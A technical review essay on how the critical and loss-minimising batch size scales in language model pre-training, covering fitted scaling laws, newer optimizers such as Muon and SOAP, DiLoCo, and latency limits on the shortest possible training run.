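Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the two. They trained language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and measured how many steps each model needed to reach a target. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which means choosing the run's length in advance. The researchers instead kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the parameters, so they could continue each run until it reached the target. In their tests, this method matched the performance of the usual schedules.

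They varied size and data in three ways:

- When data grew in proportion to model size, as in compute-optimal training, the critical batch size rose as the 0.47 power of the number of parameters.
- When every model had the same 3.07 billion tokens, it rose only as the 0.087 power.
- When a 302-million-parameter model trained on between about a quarter and four times its compute-optimal data, it rose about as much as in the first experiment.

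By these fits, a model eight times larger can use a batch 2.7 times as large if its training data grow too, but only 20 per cent larger if they do not. The 2020 rule would have predicted a clearer increase on equal data, because a larger model reaches a lower loss. Adding layers and widening them gave similar results, as did training on passages of 512 and 4,096 tokens.

They also offer theoretical support. As a network gets wider, its training approaches a limit that doesn't depend on width, so its critical batch size must stop growing too. To study the effect of data, they analysed linear regression, a much simpler learning problem, and proved that the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data. The exponent depends on how the signal is spread over the inputs but stays below two thirds, so the number of steps grows at least as fast as the cube root of the amount of data,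 though nobody has proved this for language models.

Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size more strictly than the 2018 work, as the size at which a run needs 20 per cent more data than perfect scaling would predict, rather than 100 per cent more. On the classical curve, 20 per cent extra data corresponds to a fifth of the 2018 critical batch size and six times the minimum number of steps. Their fit puts the limit for a 1.2-billion-parameter model with compute-optimal data at about 1.3 million tokens, which the same curve converts to about 6 million under the 2018 definition. Two published critical batch sizes can therefore differ several times over because of their definitions alone.

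In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the limit at particular points in a training run instead of over the whole run. They restarted training from saved copies of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, trying several batch sizes for each copy. When they multiplied the batch size by k, they multiplied the learning rate by √k, the usual rule for Adam, the most common optimizer. They compared the losses after 2 billion tokens and defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses at smaller sizes.

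For models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the limit started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The gradient noise scale underestimated this limit by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same course. McCandlish and his co-authors had found that the two agreed closely for an older type of language model. The derivation of the simplified noise scale assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in every direction, and neither assumption holds for a modern language model trained with Adam.

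The level of 17 million tokens is less certain than the early rise. At that batch size, each test lasted only about 120 steps. The tolerance of 0.01 is also large compared with how much 2 billion tokens reduce the loss late in training. According to a widely used formula for language model loss, increasing the data from 168 to 170 billion tokens lowers the loss by less than 0.001. A batch that wasted most of its data could therefore pass the test, as long as it did not raise the loss.

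Merrill and his co-authors also tested this more directly. They trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens in three ways, then lowered the learning rate to zero over another 50 billion. The first run kept a batch of 1,024 documents throughout and finished with a loss of 2.549. The second started with the same batch and doubled it after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. It took 43 per cent fewer steps than the first and finished at 2.543. The third used 4,096 documents from the start, took 75 per cent fewer steps and finished at 2.551. These losses differ by less than 0.01, which the researchers treat as no difference. On question-answering tasks, however, the first run did best and the third worst. Quadrupling a batch of 4 million tokens did little harm at this scale, though each result comes from a single run.

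### The batch size that gives the lowest loss

In experiments with AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use, the final loss for a fixed amount of text is lowest at a batch size well above one and rises on either side of it. This best size is called the *loss-minimising batch size*. The classical equation instead predicts that smaller batches always need less data, so a developer would put more than one example in a batch only to save time. The loss-minimising batch size is different from the critical batch size, which is how far a developer can go beyond the data-efficient range before the waste becomes serious.

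Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a formula that covers both. It gives the loss as

L = E₀ + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

where N is the number of parameters, M the batch size in tokens and K the number of steps. The constant E₀ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model, batch and number of steps. Each of the other three terms is the penalty for having too little of one resource, and none of them can make up entirely for another. With an infinite batch the third term vanishes, but the last one remains, so a model of a given size still needs a minimum number of steps to reach a given loss.

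The amount of text is D = M × K. For a fixed D, a larger batch lowers the third term and raises the fourth, and the loss is lowest where βB/M^β = γC/K^γ. Solving for the batch size gives

M ∝ D^(γ/(β+γ)) and K ∝ D^(β/(β+γ))

Neither expression includes model size. This agrees with what Zhang and his co-authors found about the critical batch size, but here it follows from the form of the law, which gives model size its own term.

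Schaipp fitted the law to two collections of training runs. The first, which took Li and colleagues nearly a million GPU-hours, includes models of 59 million to 1.07 billion parameters and batches of up to 4.2 million tokens. For each combination of model, batch size and amount of data, the fit uses the best learning rate tried. The resulting optimum is M = 0.67 × D^0.566, almost the same as the 0.58 × D^0.571 that Li and colleagues found by picking the best batch size at each amount of data. The three-term law needs fewer runs because the fit also uses batches that were too large or too small. With only two batch sizes for each combination of model and data, or 28 per cent of the runs, it still gives an exponent of 0.555, while picking the best batch size gives 0.210.

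The second collection, from a European consortium called OpenEuroLLM, yields rather different constants.

| Quantity | Li and colleagues' runs | OpenEuroLLM runs |
|---|---|---|
| E₀, remaining loss | about 0 | 0.26 |
| A and α, model size | 12.6 and 0.13 | 180 and 0.29 |
| B and β, batch size | 4.9 and 0.14 | 2.6 and 0.07 |
| C and γ, steps | 4.3 and 0.18 | 2.7 and 0.16 |
| γ/(β+γ), growth of best batch with data (calculated) | 0.57 | 0.69 |

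A remaining loss of zero would mean a perfect model could predict every next word with certainty, which is impossible because people have real choices in what they write. Schaipp concludes that the law does not capture the effect of model size properly and warns against using it to divide compute between model and data. The part of the law about batch size is more reliable, since forcing E₀ up to 0.73 barely changed the best batch sizes. But the two collections still differ on batch size in ways that matter for long extrapolations, as the last row shows.

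The law also predicts losses too inaccurately to estimate how much extra compute a developer uses by missing the best batch size. Schaipp therefore fitted a separate curve for each combination of model size and data. The batch sizes that waste at most 5 per cent of compute span a factor of about four, from half the best size to twice it, because the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. A developer can thus halve the number of steps with about 5 per cent more compute. The critical batch size of Zhang and his co-authors is somewhat above this range. For 24 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount for their largest model, it is 1.3 million tokens, while Schaipp's law gives a best batch size of about 0.5 million.

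Large training runs provide a loose check of the law far outside the range of the fit. For the four runs compared at the beginning, it gives these best batch sizes:

| Run | Tokens | Batch size used | Best batch size by Schaipp's law (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neurograf v1*, 6B model | 131 billion | 2.1 million | 1.3 million |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 3B model | 500 billion | 2.0 million | 2.8 million |
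| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 101 million, then 134 million | 20 million |
| Laguna XS.2 | over 30 trillion | 24 million | 28 million |

Three of the four developers chose a batch size within a factor of two of the calculated value. Arcee trained Trinity Large with about five times the calculated value at first and more than six times later, which is why that run needed so few steps. Arcee may have accepted wasting some data, or its recipe may tolerate larger batches than the small models in the fit did. Trinity and Laguna are both mixture-of-experts models, a type Schaipp excluded when using Li and colleagues' runs.

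### Does the classical equation survive modern schedules?

Many developers now use a *warmup-stable-decay* schedule, in which the learning rate rises quickly at the start, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the classical equation fails during the stable phase.

Their evidence is a set of loss curves that cross. The classical equation can be rewritten as E = Emin + B × Smin, which implies that a larger batch needs more data to reach any given loss. This was true at first in their runs, but at lower losses the larger batch needed less data. They trained models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 to 120 billion tokens, with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens.

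The explanation follows from the formula for the expected fall in the loss. If the learning rate stays fixed, the noise penalty ½η² tr(HΣ)/B stays as well, while the progress η|G|² shrinks as the model improves. Eventually the two cancel and the model stops learning. With some simplifications, progress continues only while

B > ½ η B_noise

Since the noise scale rises during training, a batch that was large enough at the beginning becomes too small. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the hyperbola with a curve in three pieces. The curve has a minimum batch size, below which the model never reaches the target loss, and an optimal batch size, which reaches the target with the least data. Both batch sizes rise as the target loss gets lower.

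The experiment does not show that a constant learning rate makes the equation fail. McCandlish and his co-authors also used constant rates for most tasks, but they searched for the best rate at each batch size, and their derivation depends on this. Zhou and his co-authors used 0.0006 for every batch size in the fit, although a small batch needs a small learning rate, and they list this as a limitation. Zhang and his co-authors also kept the rate constant, but they tuned it and averaged the parameters over time, and a classical equation described their curves well. The 2018 theory would predict the crossing curves if the learning rate was too high for the small batches.

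The classical equation has a problem at small batch sizes, since Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each batch size and still found a best batch well above one. This matters less for serial time, which depends on large batches, where the new formula behaves like the old one. As the batch grows without limit, the number of steps approaches a minimum above zero, and the amount of data rises steeply.

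Zhou and his co-authors propose enlarging the batch as training proceeds. In two larger models, increasing the batch from 2 to 4, 5 and then 6 million tokens, with a change every 125 billion tokens, gave a lower loss and better test results than a constant batch of 4 million. But over 500 billion tokens, that schedule takes about 140,000 serial steps, compared with 125,000 for the constant batch. Merrill and his co-authors, by contrast, used a similar schedule to reduce the number of serial steps.

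### How the number of steps grows with data

If the usable batch size grows as D^x, the number of steps grows as D^(1−x). If x were 1, a developer could train on any amount of text in the same number of steps. All the measured exponents are well below 1.

Compute-optimal training on 100 times as much text also uses a model 100 times larger, so it takes 10,000 times the compute. The table shows how much the batch size and the number of steps grow with that increase. Its values are all calculated from fitted exponents, and applying those exponents to the largest runs is extrapolation, because the fits by Schaipp and by Zhang and his co-authors rest on models of about a billion parameters or fewer. The exponent of 0.38 comes from Bergsma and colleagues (2025), as reported by Schaipp. The row for one third is a more pessimistic assumption, and the last row assumes that the usable batch size has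 stopped growing, as the plateau in the OLMo measurements might suggest.

| Growth of batch size with data | Basis | Batch size grows | Steps grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| D^0.69 | Schaipp, OpenEuroLLM runs | 24-fold | 4-fold |
| D^0.57 | Schaipp, Li and colleagues' runs | 14-fold | 7-fold |
| D^0.47 | Zhang and colleagues, critical batch size | 9-fold | 11-fold |
| D^0.38 | Bergsma and colleagues, loss-minimising batch size | 6-fold | 17-fold |
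| D^(1/3) | assumption | 5-fold | 22-fold |
| constant | assumption | none | 100-fold |

Schaipp's first fit gives a best batch size of 1.1 million tokens and about 89,000 steps for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. For a 500-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, it gives a best batch size of 15 million tokens and about 660,000 steps.

The rows mix critical and loss-minimising batch sizes, but a constant-factor difference in batch size doesn't change how fast the number of steps grows with scale. A developer who always uses three times the best batch size takes a third as many steps at every scale, so the growth rate stays the same. It also stays the same under a schedule that saves 43 per cent of the steps in every run, and would change only if the exponent changed.

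The exponent is also the hardest quantity to estimate. Schaipp fitted the best batch sizes in Li and colleagues' runs directly, once with all the data and once without the largest amount of text for each model size. The exponent fell from 0.58 to 0.47, which raises the forecast growth in steps from about 7-fold to 12-fold. Leaving out some existing runs was enough to change the forecast by more than half, and a hundredfold extrapolation extends the range of data much further than those runs did. Merrill and colleagues add that the growth they observed within a run may not be enough to produce the square-root law that others report between runs. If the usable batch size stops growing at some point, every further doubling of the data doubles the number of steps.

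The increase in steps comes almost entirely from using more data. Training a larger model on the same text takes about the same number of steps, though each step requires more computation. Many developers train a smaller model on far more text than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. With the same training compute, a model a quarter of the size can train on four times the text and, with an exponent of 0.57, needs about 1.8 times as many steps.

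The limit depends on the optimizer as well as on the data, and the language-model fits come mostly from runs with Adam or AdamW. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* that critical batch sizes were much larger for Adam and for K-FAC, an optimizer that uses an estimate of the curvature, than for plain gradient descent.

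## Can better optimizers or looser synchronisation raise that limit?

With a very large batch, the noise in the gradient almost disappears, and curvature limits how far each step can go. For example, the loss ½(100x² + y²) curves a hundred times more sharply along x than along y. Above a learning rate of 0.02, gradient descent overshoots along x by more with each step. At 0.01 it brings x to zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1 per cent per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. An optimizer that divides each part of the gradient by the curvature in that direction reaches the minimum in one step.

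That optimizer also moves y a hundred times further in response to any error in the gradient, so it needs a large batch to benefit. Correcting for curvature reduces the minimum number of steps much more than the minimum number of examples, which raises the critical batch size, the ratio of minimum examples to minimum steps. The limit therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

### What the optimizers compute

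A full description of curvature has one entry for every pair of parameters, or more than 10¹⁶ entries for a model with only 150 million parameters. Practical optimizers store far less. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. It ignores how parameters vary together.

Muon works on whole weight matrices, which hold most of a language model's parameters. It keeps a running average of each matrix's gradient. This average can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each separate direction in it. Muon sets all the strengths to roughly one and moves the weights along UVᵀ, so a few strong directions no longer dominate the update. Calculating UΣVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon repeats a short series of matrix multiplications that pushes the strengths towards one.

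SOAP also records how the rows of each gradient matrix vary together, and how the columns do. It uses these records to calculate axes along which the correlations nearly vanish. It then rotates the gradient onto those axes, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia, shows that SOAP's update reduces approximately to Muon's if both drop their running averages.

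Full Gauss-Newton covers all the layers together. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested it to find out how much the cheaper methods give up. Each update replaces the model with a straight-line approximation around the current parameters, and the loss with a quadratic one. It then looks for the parameters that minimise this simplified loss, which amounts to

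θ(new) = θ − Γ⁻¹g

where g is the gradient and Γ, the Gauss-Newton matrix, includes the curvature of the loss but not that of the model. Finally, a line search tries several fractions of the proposed move on the real model and keeps the best.

### How much larger the batch can be

Abreu and colleagues compared these optimizers on a 150-million-parameter model, first measuring how the number of steps to a loss of 3.4 fell as the batch grew. They then counted the steps to a loss of 3.25, with each optimizer at a batch size beyond which increases barely helped. These batch sizes were 40 million tokens for AdamW and Muon, 120 million for a version of Gauss-Newton that treats each layer separately, and 240 million for SOAP and full Gauss-Newton. The step counts leave out a short warm-up with AdamW.

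| Optimizer | Batch size at which steps to loss 3.4 level off | Steps to loss 3.25 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | about 4 million tokens | not stated |
| Muon | between 12 and 40 million | about 860 (calculated) |
| SOAP | between 12 and 40 million | 292 |
| Gauss-Newton, each layer separately | not measured | 78 |
| Full Gauss-Newton | still falling at 40 million | 54 |

The usable batch is at least three times larger for Muon and SOAP than for AdamW. The Gauss-Newton figures are less useful for estimating serial time, because the researchers find each update by running Muon on the simplified loss, and every inner step starts from the result of the one before. An inner step uses 131,072 tokens, so one update on 240 million tokens contains about 1,830 inner steps, and 54 updates contain nearly 100,000.

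Ordinary Muon with a batch of 131,072 tokens would take just as many steps to process the same text. Abreu and colleagues treat such a run as the upper bound on their method's performance, and report that their implementation is about 1.5 times slower than standard training. Full Gauss-Newton would save serial time only if someone could calculate each update with far fewer sequential operations. The layer-by-layer result is encouraging because different chips could work on different layers at once.

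*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) tested Muon on models of 100 million to 4 billion parameters, with batches of 128,000 to 16 million tokens. At the same batch size, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens, and therefore 10 to 15 per cent fewer steps. This advantage stayed constant or grew as batch size increased.

If Muon's advantage is the same at every batch size, both optimizers begin to waste data at the same batch size. Muon then shortens every run by the same fraction but doesn't change the critical batch size. It raises the limit only if its advantage grows with the batch size. Essential AI saw the advantage grow mainly at higher losses, which a model passes through early in training, so the evidence for a higher limit is weaker at lower losses.

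*Hypersphere optimization* rescales each weight matrix to a fixed size after every step. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) combines this with Muon in a 208-million-parameter model trained on 10.4 billion tokens. With the learning rate tuned for each batch size, the best loss varied by no more than 0.001 across batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, and by no more than 0.004 across batches of up to 2 million. Increasing the batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens reduced the number of steps from about 40,000 to about 5,000. For AdamW, Schaipp's law gives a loss-minimising batch size of about 300,000 tokens for this amount of text.

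The experiment gives only a lower bound on the critical batch size, because even the largest batch did little harm. The limit could be 3 million tokens or 30 million. It is also unclear how much of the tolerance for large batches comes from the optimizer, since the experiment did not include AdamW at the same batch sizes.

Khona and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, training a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens. This takes about 120,000 steps with AdamW and a batch of 25 million tokens, and took roughly a third as many with Muon and a batch of 75 million. The Muon model scored slightly higher on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and slightly lower on coding. For a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, Muon with twice AdamW's batch gave a lower loss but also a lower mathematics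 score.

Part of this tolerance comes from the architecture. Each token passes through only 6 of the 128 experts in a layer of the smaller model, so with a batch of 75 million tokens, the average expert learns from about 3.5 million tokens per step. Only the shared parts of the network learn from the full batch. This may also help explain why Arcee could train Trinity Large with a batch so much larger than Schaipp's law gives.

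### Tuning, scale and extra work

Researchers have overestimated the benefits of large-batch optimizers before. In 2019 Yang You and colleagues reported that LAMB, an optimizer designed for large batches, outperformed Adam when training the language model BERT with 16,384 or more sequences per batch. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) repeated the comparison with better settings for Adam. With 32,768 sequences per batch, Adam reached a lower loss than LAMB (1.277 versus 1.342).

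The recent studies have similar weaknesses. Khona and colleagues chose learning rates that match the average update size across optimizers, rather than tuning the rate separately for each one. In their main Muon experiments, they also started the larger-batch runs with small batches and increased them gradually. The AdamW baseline at 25 million tokens had no ramp-up, which may account for some of Muon's advantage. They report that AdamW still degraded at larger batch sizes, where it did get the same ramp-up. Abreu and colleagues tuned the optimizers thoroughly for a 45-million-parameter model but less fully for the larger one.

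*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers. The fastest, which included Muon and SOAP, trained models of 0.1 billion parameters 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but models of 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast. The ranking of two optimizers could also reverse late in a run as the learning rate fell. This casts some doubt on Essential AI's results, which appear to come from several points along each run. But Ma measured training speed, not the largest usable batch, so the tolerance for large batches could persist in larger models even if the speed-up disappears. The Nvidia results suggest that the tolerance does persist.

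Better updates also take longer to calculate. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports that, for a model with 760 million parameters, one iteration takes 15 per cent longer with Muon than with AdamW, and 2.3 times as long with SOAP. SOAP would therefore have to cut the number of steps by 57 per cent to match AdamW's total training time. The paper's simplified version of SOAP takes only 17 per cent longer per iteration than AdamW and achieves nearly the same loss as SOAP.

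SOAP's loss in that comparison is 0.015 lower than Muon's, a gap small enough for tuning to matter. In the tuning tables of *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), doubling a Muon variant's learning rate from its best value raised the loss by the same amount.

The usual way to reduce SOAP's computation is to recalculate its axes only every ten steps or so. Khona and colleagues found that this fails with large batches. The axes were out of date by the time SOAP used them, and the training of an 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Recalculating them at every step, with the current gradient included, fixed the problem but brought back the extra computation.

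Essential AI points out that Muon's extra arithmetic becomes a smaller share of the total computation as the batch grows, but its share of the time may not shrink. If a developer adds chips in proportion to the batch, each chip spends as long on the gradient as before, so the optimizer's share of the step time shrinks only if the new chips also take on some of its work. Khona and colleagues therefore assign the matrices of different layers to different GPUs. Within each matrix, though, their version of Muon performs 16 rounds of three multiplications, and each of the 48 depends on the result of an earlier one. This work makes each step take longer, which partly offsets the time saved by taking fewer steps.

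### Workers that synchronise occasionally

In ordinary training, all copies of the model combine their gradients at every step, which requires a fast network. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a 2023 method for training across data centres with slow links between them. A *worker* here is a group of chips that holds its own copy of the model. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, used the following procedure in most of their experiments:

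1. All workers start from the same parameters.
2. Each worker takes 30 steps with AdamW on its own data, without contacting the others.
3. Each worker calculates how far its parameters have moved, and the workers average these changes.
4. A second optimizer treats the average as a gradient, adds momentum from earlier rounds and sends the updated parameters to every worker.

DiLoCo's workers synchronise a thirtieth as often, but they don't take fewer steps, because Charles and colleagues divide each batch among them. With four workers and a total batch of 1 million tokens, each worker processes 250,000 tokens per step, and a billion tokens still take 1,000 steps in sequence. DiLoCo reduces the number of serial steps only if the total batch can grow.

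The next table compares DiLoCo's final loss with that of ordinary training on the same amount of text. The percentages are calculated from the published losses, and a minus sign means DiLoCo's loss was lower.

| Parameters | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.8% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
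| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

Adding workers generally raises the loss, because their parameters drift apart between synchronisations and each worker learns from a smaller share of the batch. This penalty shrinks as models grow to 2.4 billion parameters, a trend Charles and colleagues emphasise, but with four workers it then stays at about 0.3 per cent. The two largest models were trained with settings predicted from smaller ones, so better tuning might reduce the penalty further.

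DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches than ordinary training. According to the fitted formulas, the best total batch for a 10-billion-parameter model is about twice as large when DiLoCo uses one worker, and about three times as large when it uses two. The two-worker run would then take about a third as many serial steps as ordinary training, with a slightly lower loss. Much of this gain must come from the second optimizer's momentum, since a single worker has no others to average with. Adding more workers helps less, since each doubling of their number raises the best batch size by only about 27 per cent.

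A constant saving would not change how fast the number of steps grows, but the fits suggest that DiLoCo also slows this growth. In these experiments, the amount of data, D, grew in proportion to model size, and the best batch size grew as D^0.28 in ordinary training and as D^0.48 in DiLoCo with two workers. With 100 times as much text, the number of steps would therefore grow 27-fold in ordinary training and 11-fold with DiLoCo. However, other researchers' measurements of ordinary training give exponents between 0.38 and 0.69, a range that includes DiLoCo's. The slower growth may therefore come more from an unusually low baseline exponent than from DiLoCo itself.

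## What is the shortest possible duration of a large training run?

A training run can't be shorter than its number of gradient steps multiplied by the latency of each step. Larger batches and better optimizers reduce the number of steps, while the latency depends on how finely engineers can divide a single step among chips. Under the assumptions of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as large as any with a public compute estimate, could finish in about ten hours if its developer had unlimited chips. Under the same assumptions, no three-month run could exceed roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

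### Dividing a step among chips

Large runs combine several of the four ways to divide the work, which differ in how often the chips have to communicate:

- *Data parallelism*, which divides the batch among copies of the model, requires an exchange of gradients once per step.
- *Tensor parallelism*, which splits the weight matrices, requires an exchange after every one or two multiplications.
- *Pipeline parallelism*, which puts different layers on different chips, requires a transfer wherever one chip's layers end and the next chip's begin.
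- *Expert parallelism*, which spreads out the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, requires transfers in every block to get each token to its expert.

Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil worked, summarized the paper in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which gives the language model Falcon-180B as an example. Its developers ran 64 copies of the model, divided each copy into 8 pipeline stages and split the matrices in each stage across 8 GPUs, for a total of 4,096 GPUs.

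In a pipeline, each stage is idle until the stage before it has finished. Engineers reduce this idle time by splitting the batch into *microbatches* and sending them through one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, the chips are idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. With eight stages, that is 88 per cent if the batch goes through in one piece and 18 per cent if it is split into 32. A schedule that Qi and colleagues published in 2024 removes all the idle time by postponing part of the backward pass.

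None of these methods removes the serial dependencies between layers and between steps. A pipeline keeps its stages busy with different tokens, but each token still goes through the layers in order, and its gradient comes back through them in reverse.

### The minimum time for a step

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify a language model to a stack of L blocks (L here counts blocks and has nothing to do with the loss). Each block has two weight matrices, used one after the other, so the forward pass is a chain of 2L multiplications. In the backward pass, every matrix requires two multiplications. One gives the gradient for the weights, which can wait or run on another chip. The other gives the gradient that the layer below needs before it can start, so it belongs to the chain. The backward pass therefore adds another 2L multiplications, and

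step latency ≥ 4 × L × t_L

where t_L is the latency of one multiplication together with its communication. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the researchers found that even a tiny multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds with standard software. Exchanging results with other chips also takes microseconds, so they set t_L at 9. A model with 100 blocks then needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per step. At that pace, the 138,800 steps of Arcee's Trinity Large would take about eight minutes instead of 33 days.

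A compute-optimal run with N parameters uses 20N tokens, so with a batch of b tokens it takes 20N/b steps. Its duration t must satisfy

t ≥ (20N / b) × 4 × L × t_L

which limits the size of the model to

N ≤ (b / L) × t / (80 × t_L)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the batch size b at 4 million tokens, close to that of GPT-3. In three months, or about 7.9 million seconds, the largest model that can be trained has about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ (440 trillion) parameters. It trains on 8.8 quadrillion tokens in 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds each, using about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips would not make it possible to train a larger compute-optimal model in that time, a limit known as the *latency wall*. Because compute depends on the square of every input, the researchers consider the figure accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

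The same formula gives the shortest possible run for a given amount of compute. The optimal number of parameters grows as the square root of compute, and so does the minimum duration if batch size and depth stay the same. The values in the next table are for a batch size of 4 million tokens and a depth of 100 blocks.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Gradient steps | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|---|
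| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 1.4 million | 1.4 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 trillion | 10 million | 10 hours |
| 2 × 10²⁸ | 13 trillion | 65 million | 2.7 days |
| 10³⁰ | 91 trillion | 460 million | 19 days |
| 2.3 × 10³¹ | 440 trillion | 2.2 billion | 3 months |
| 10³² | 910 trillion | 4.6 billion | 6 months |

The formula contains no term for how fast a chip calculates. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, an influential image classifier, on two GTX 580 graphics cards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* guesses that such a card needed 22.5 microseconds for a minimal multiplication and 5 microseconds for a network message. The total is about three times the 9 microseconds assumed for current chips, so the three-month ceiling for GTX 580s would be about a ninth of today's. Nvidia's H100 performs some 600 times as many operations per second as a GTX 580, though at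 lower precision.

### When chips wait for data

Dividing the work into smaller matrix multiplications makes the chips inefficient long before a run reaches the latency wall. Multiplying two matrices with d rows and d columns takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers to and from memory, so halving d reduces the arithmetic eightfold and the data movement only fourfold. On an H100, the arithmetic units sit idle during memory transfers if the matrices have fewer than about 900 rows and columns. Chips that share a multiplication are also slowed by the network, which is slower than memory.

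*Utilization* is the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity that goes into training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the best combination of the four methods at each scale, to find where utilization starts to fall. They set the limit where it drops below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain. For three-month runs of dense models, the limit is 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with Nvidia's V100 chips, 3 × 10²⁸ with the A100 and 2 × 10²⁸ with the newer H100. The H100's limit is lower than the A100's because Nvidia increased arithmetic speed more than memory and network bandwidth.

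Past this bandwidth limit, extra chips still shorten the run, but each one contributes less, so a faster run costs more. The researchers expect utilization to fall roughly as the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would do between 4.6 and 5.6 times as much work. At the latency wall, ten times as many chips would do no more work, so the run could not be made any shorter.

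Latency also makes training runs inefficient before it makes them impossible. Keeping every stage of a full-length pipeline busy takes about 2L microbatches, and each chip performs six multiplications on every microbatch. An efficient step therefore lasts at least 12 × L × t_L, three times the absolute minimum. An efficient three-month run can train a model with a third of the parameters that the absolute minimum would allow, using a ninth of the compute, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

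The simulator also estimates the effect of better hardware. NVLink, Nvidia's fastest connection between chips, linked the H100s in groups of eight, and a slower network linked the groups.

| Hardware | Largest dense three-month run at good utilization (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, all latencies cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, both changes | 5 × 10³¹ |
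| H100, latencies cut tenfold and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ |

Lower latency alone raises the limit fivefold and faster links alone raise it twentyfold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold. The limits in the last two rows exceed the original latency wall because cutting latency tenfold raises the wall a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that present technology allows latency below 0.9 microseconds, since that is only several times as long as a chip takes to read its own memory.

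### What would move the wall

Latency limits how many tokens a model can process in order, and this limits model size only because each parameter needs a certain number of tokens. With the values above, a model can process 8.8 quadrillion tokens in three months. A developer who used 10 tokens per parameter instead of 20 could train a model twice as large with twice the compute, but Epoch AI considers this an implausible way around the latency limit because the compute would produce a worse model. Using 200 tokens per parameter would lower the maximum model size and compute tenfold.

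Mixture-of-experts models may need more text as well. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, an independent forecast by Vladimir Nesov (2026), assumes 240 tokens per active parameter when one parameter in thirty is active. The three-month ceiling would then be about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. These models may also tolerate larger batches, which would raise the ceiling further.

Doubling the batch size quadruples the ceiling, while doubling the depth or the latency cuts it to a quarter. Batch size and depth both tend to grow with the model, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that the two effects roughly cancel. In the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained for their 2022 estimate, depth grew as the 0.27 power of the number of parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that batch size grows as the cube root of the amount of data, a lower exponent than any of those measured.

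If the ratio of batch size to depth grows as compute to the power α, the ceiling C satisfies

C / C₀ = (W / C₀) × (C / C₀)^(2α)

where C₀ is the compute of a reference run and W is the ceiling if batch size and depth stay as they were in that run. Solving for C gives

C = C₀ × (W / C₀)^(1/(1 − 2α))

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's reference run uses 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens. The next table applies their formula to several rates of batch growth, assuming that depth grows as it does in Hoffmann and colleagues' models.

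| Growth of batch size with data | Three-month ceiling (FLOP, calculated) |
|---|---|
| none | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| D^(1/3), Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption | 8 × 10³¹ |
| D^0.38 | 2 × 10³² |
| D^0.47 | 2 × 10³³ |
| D^0.57 | 5 × 10³⁴ |
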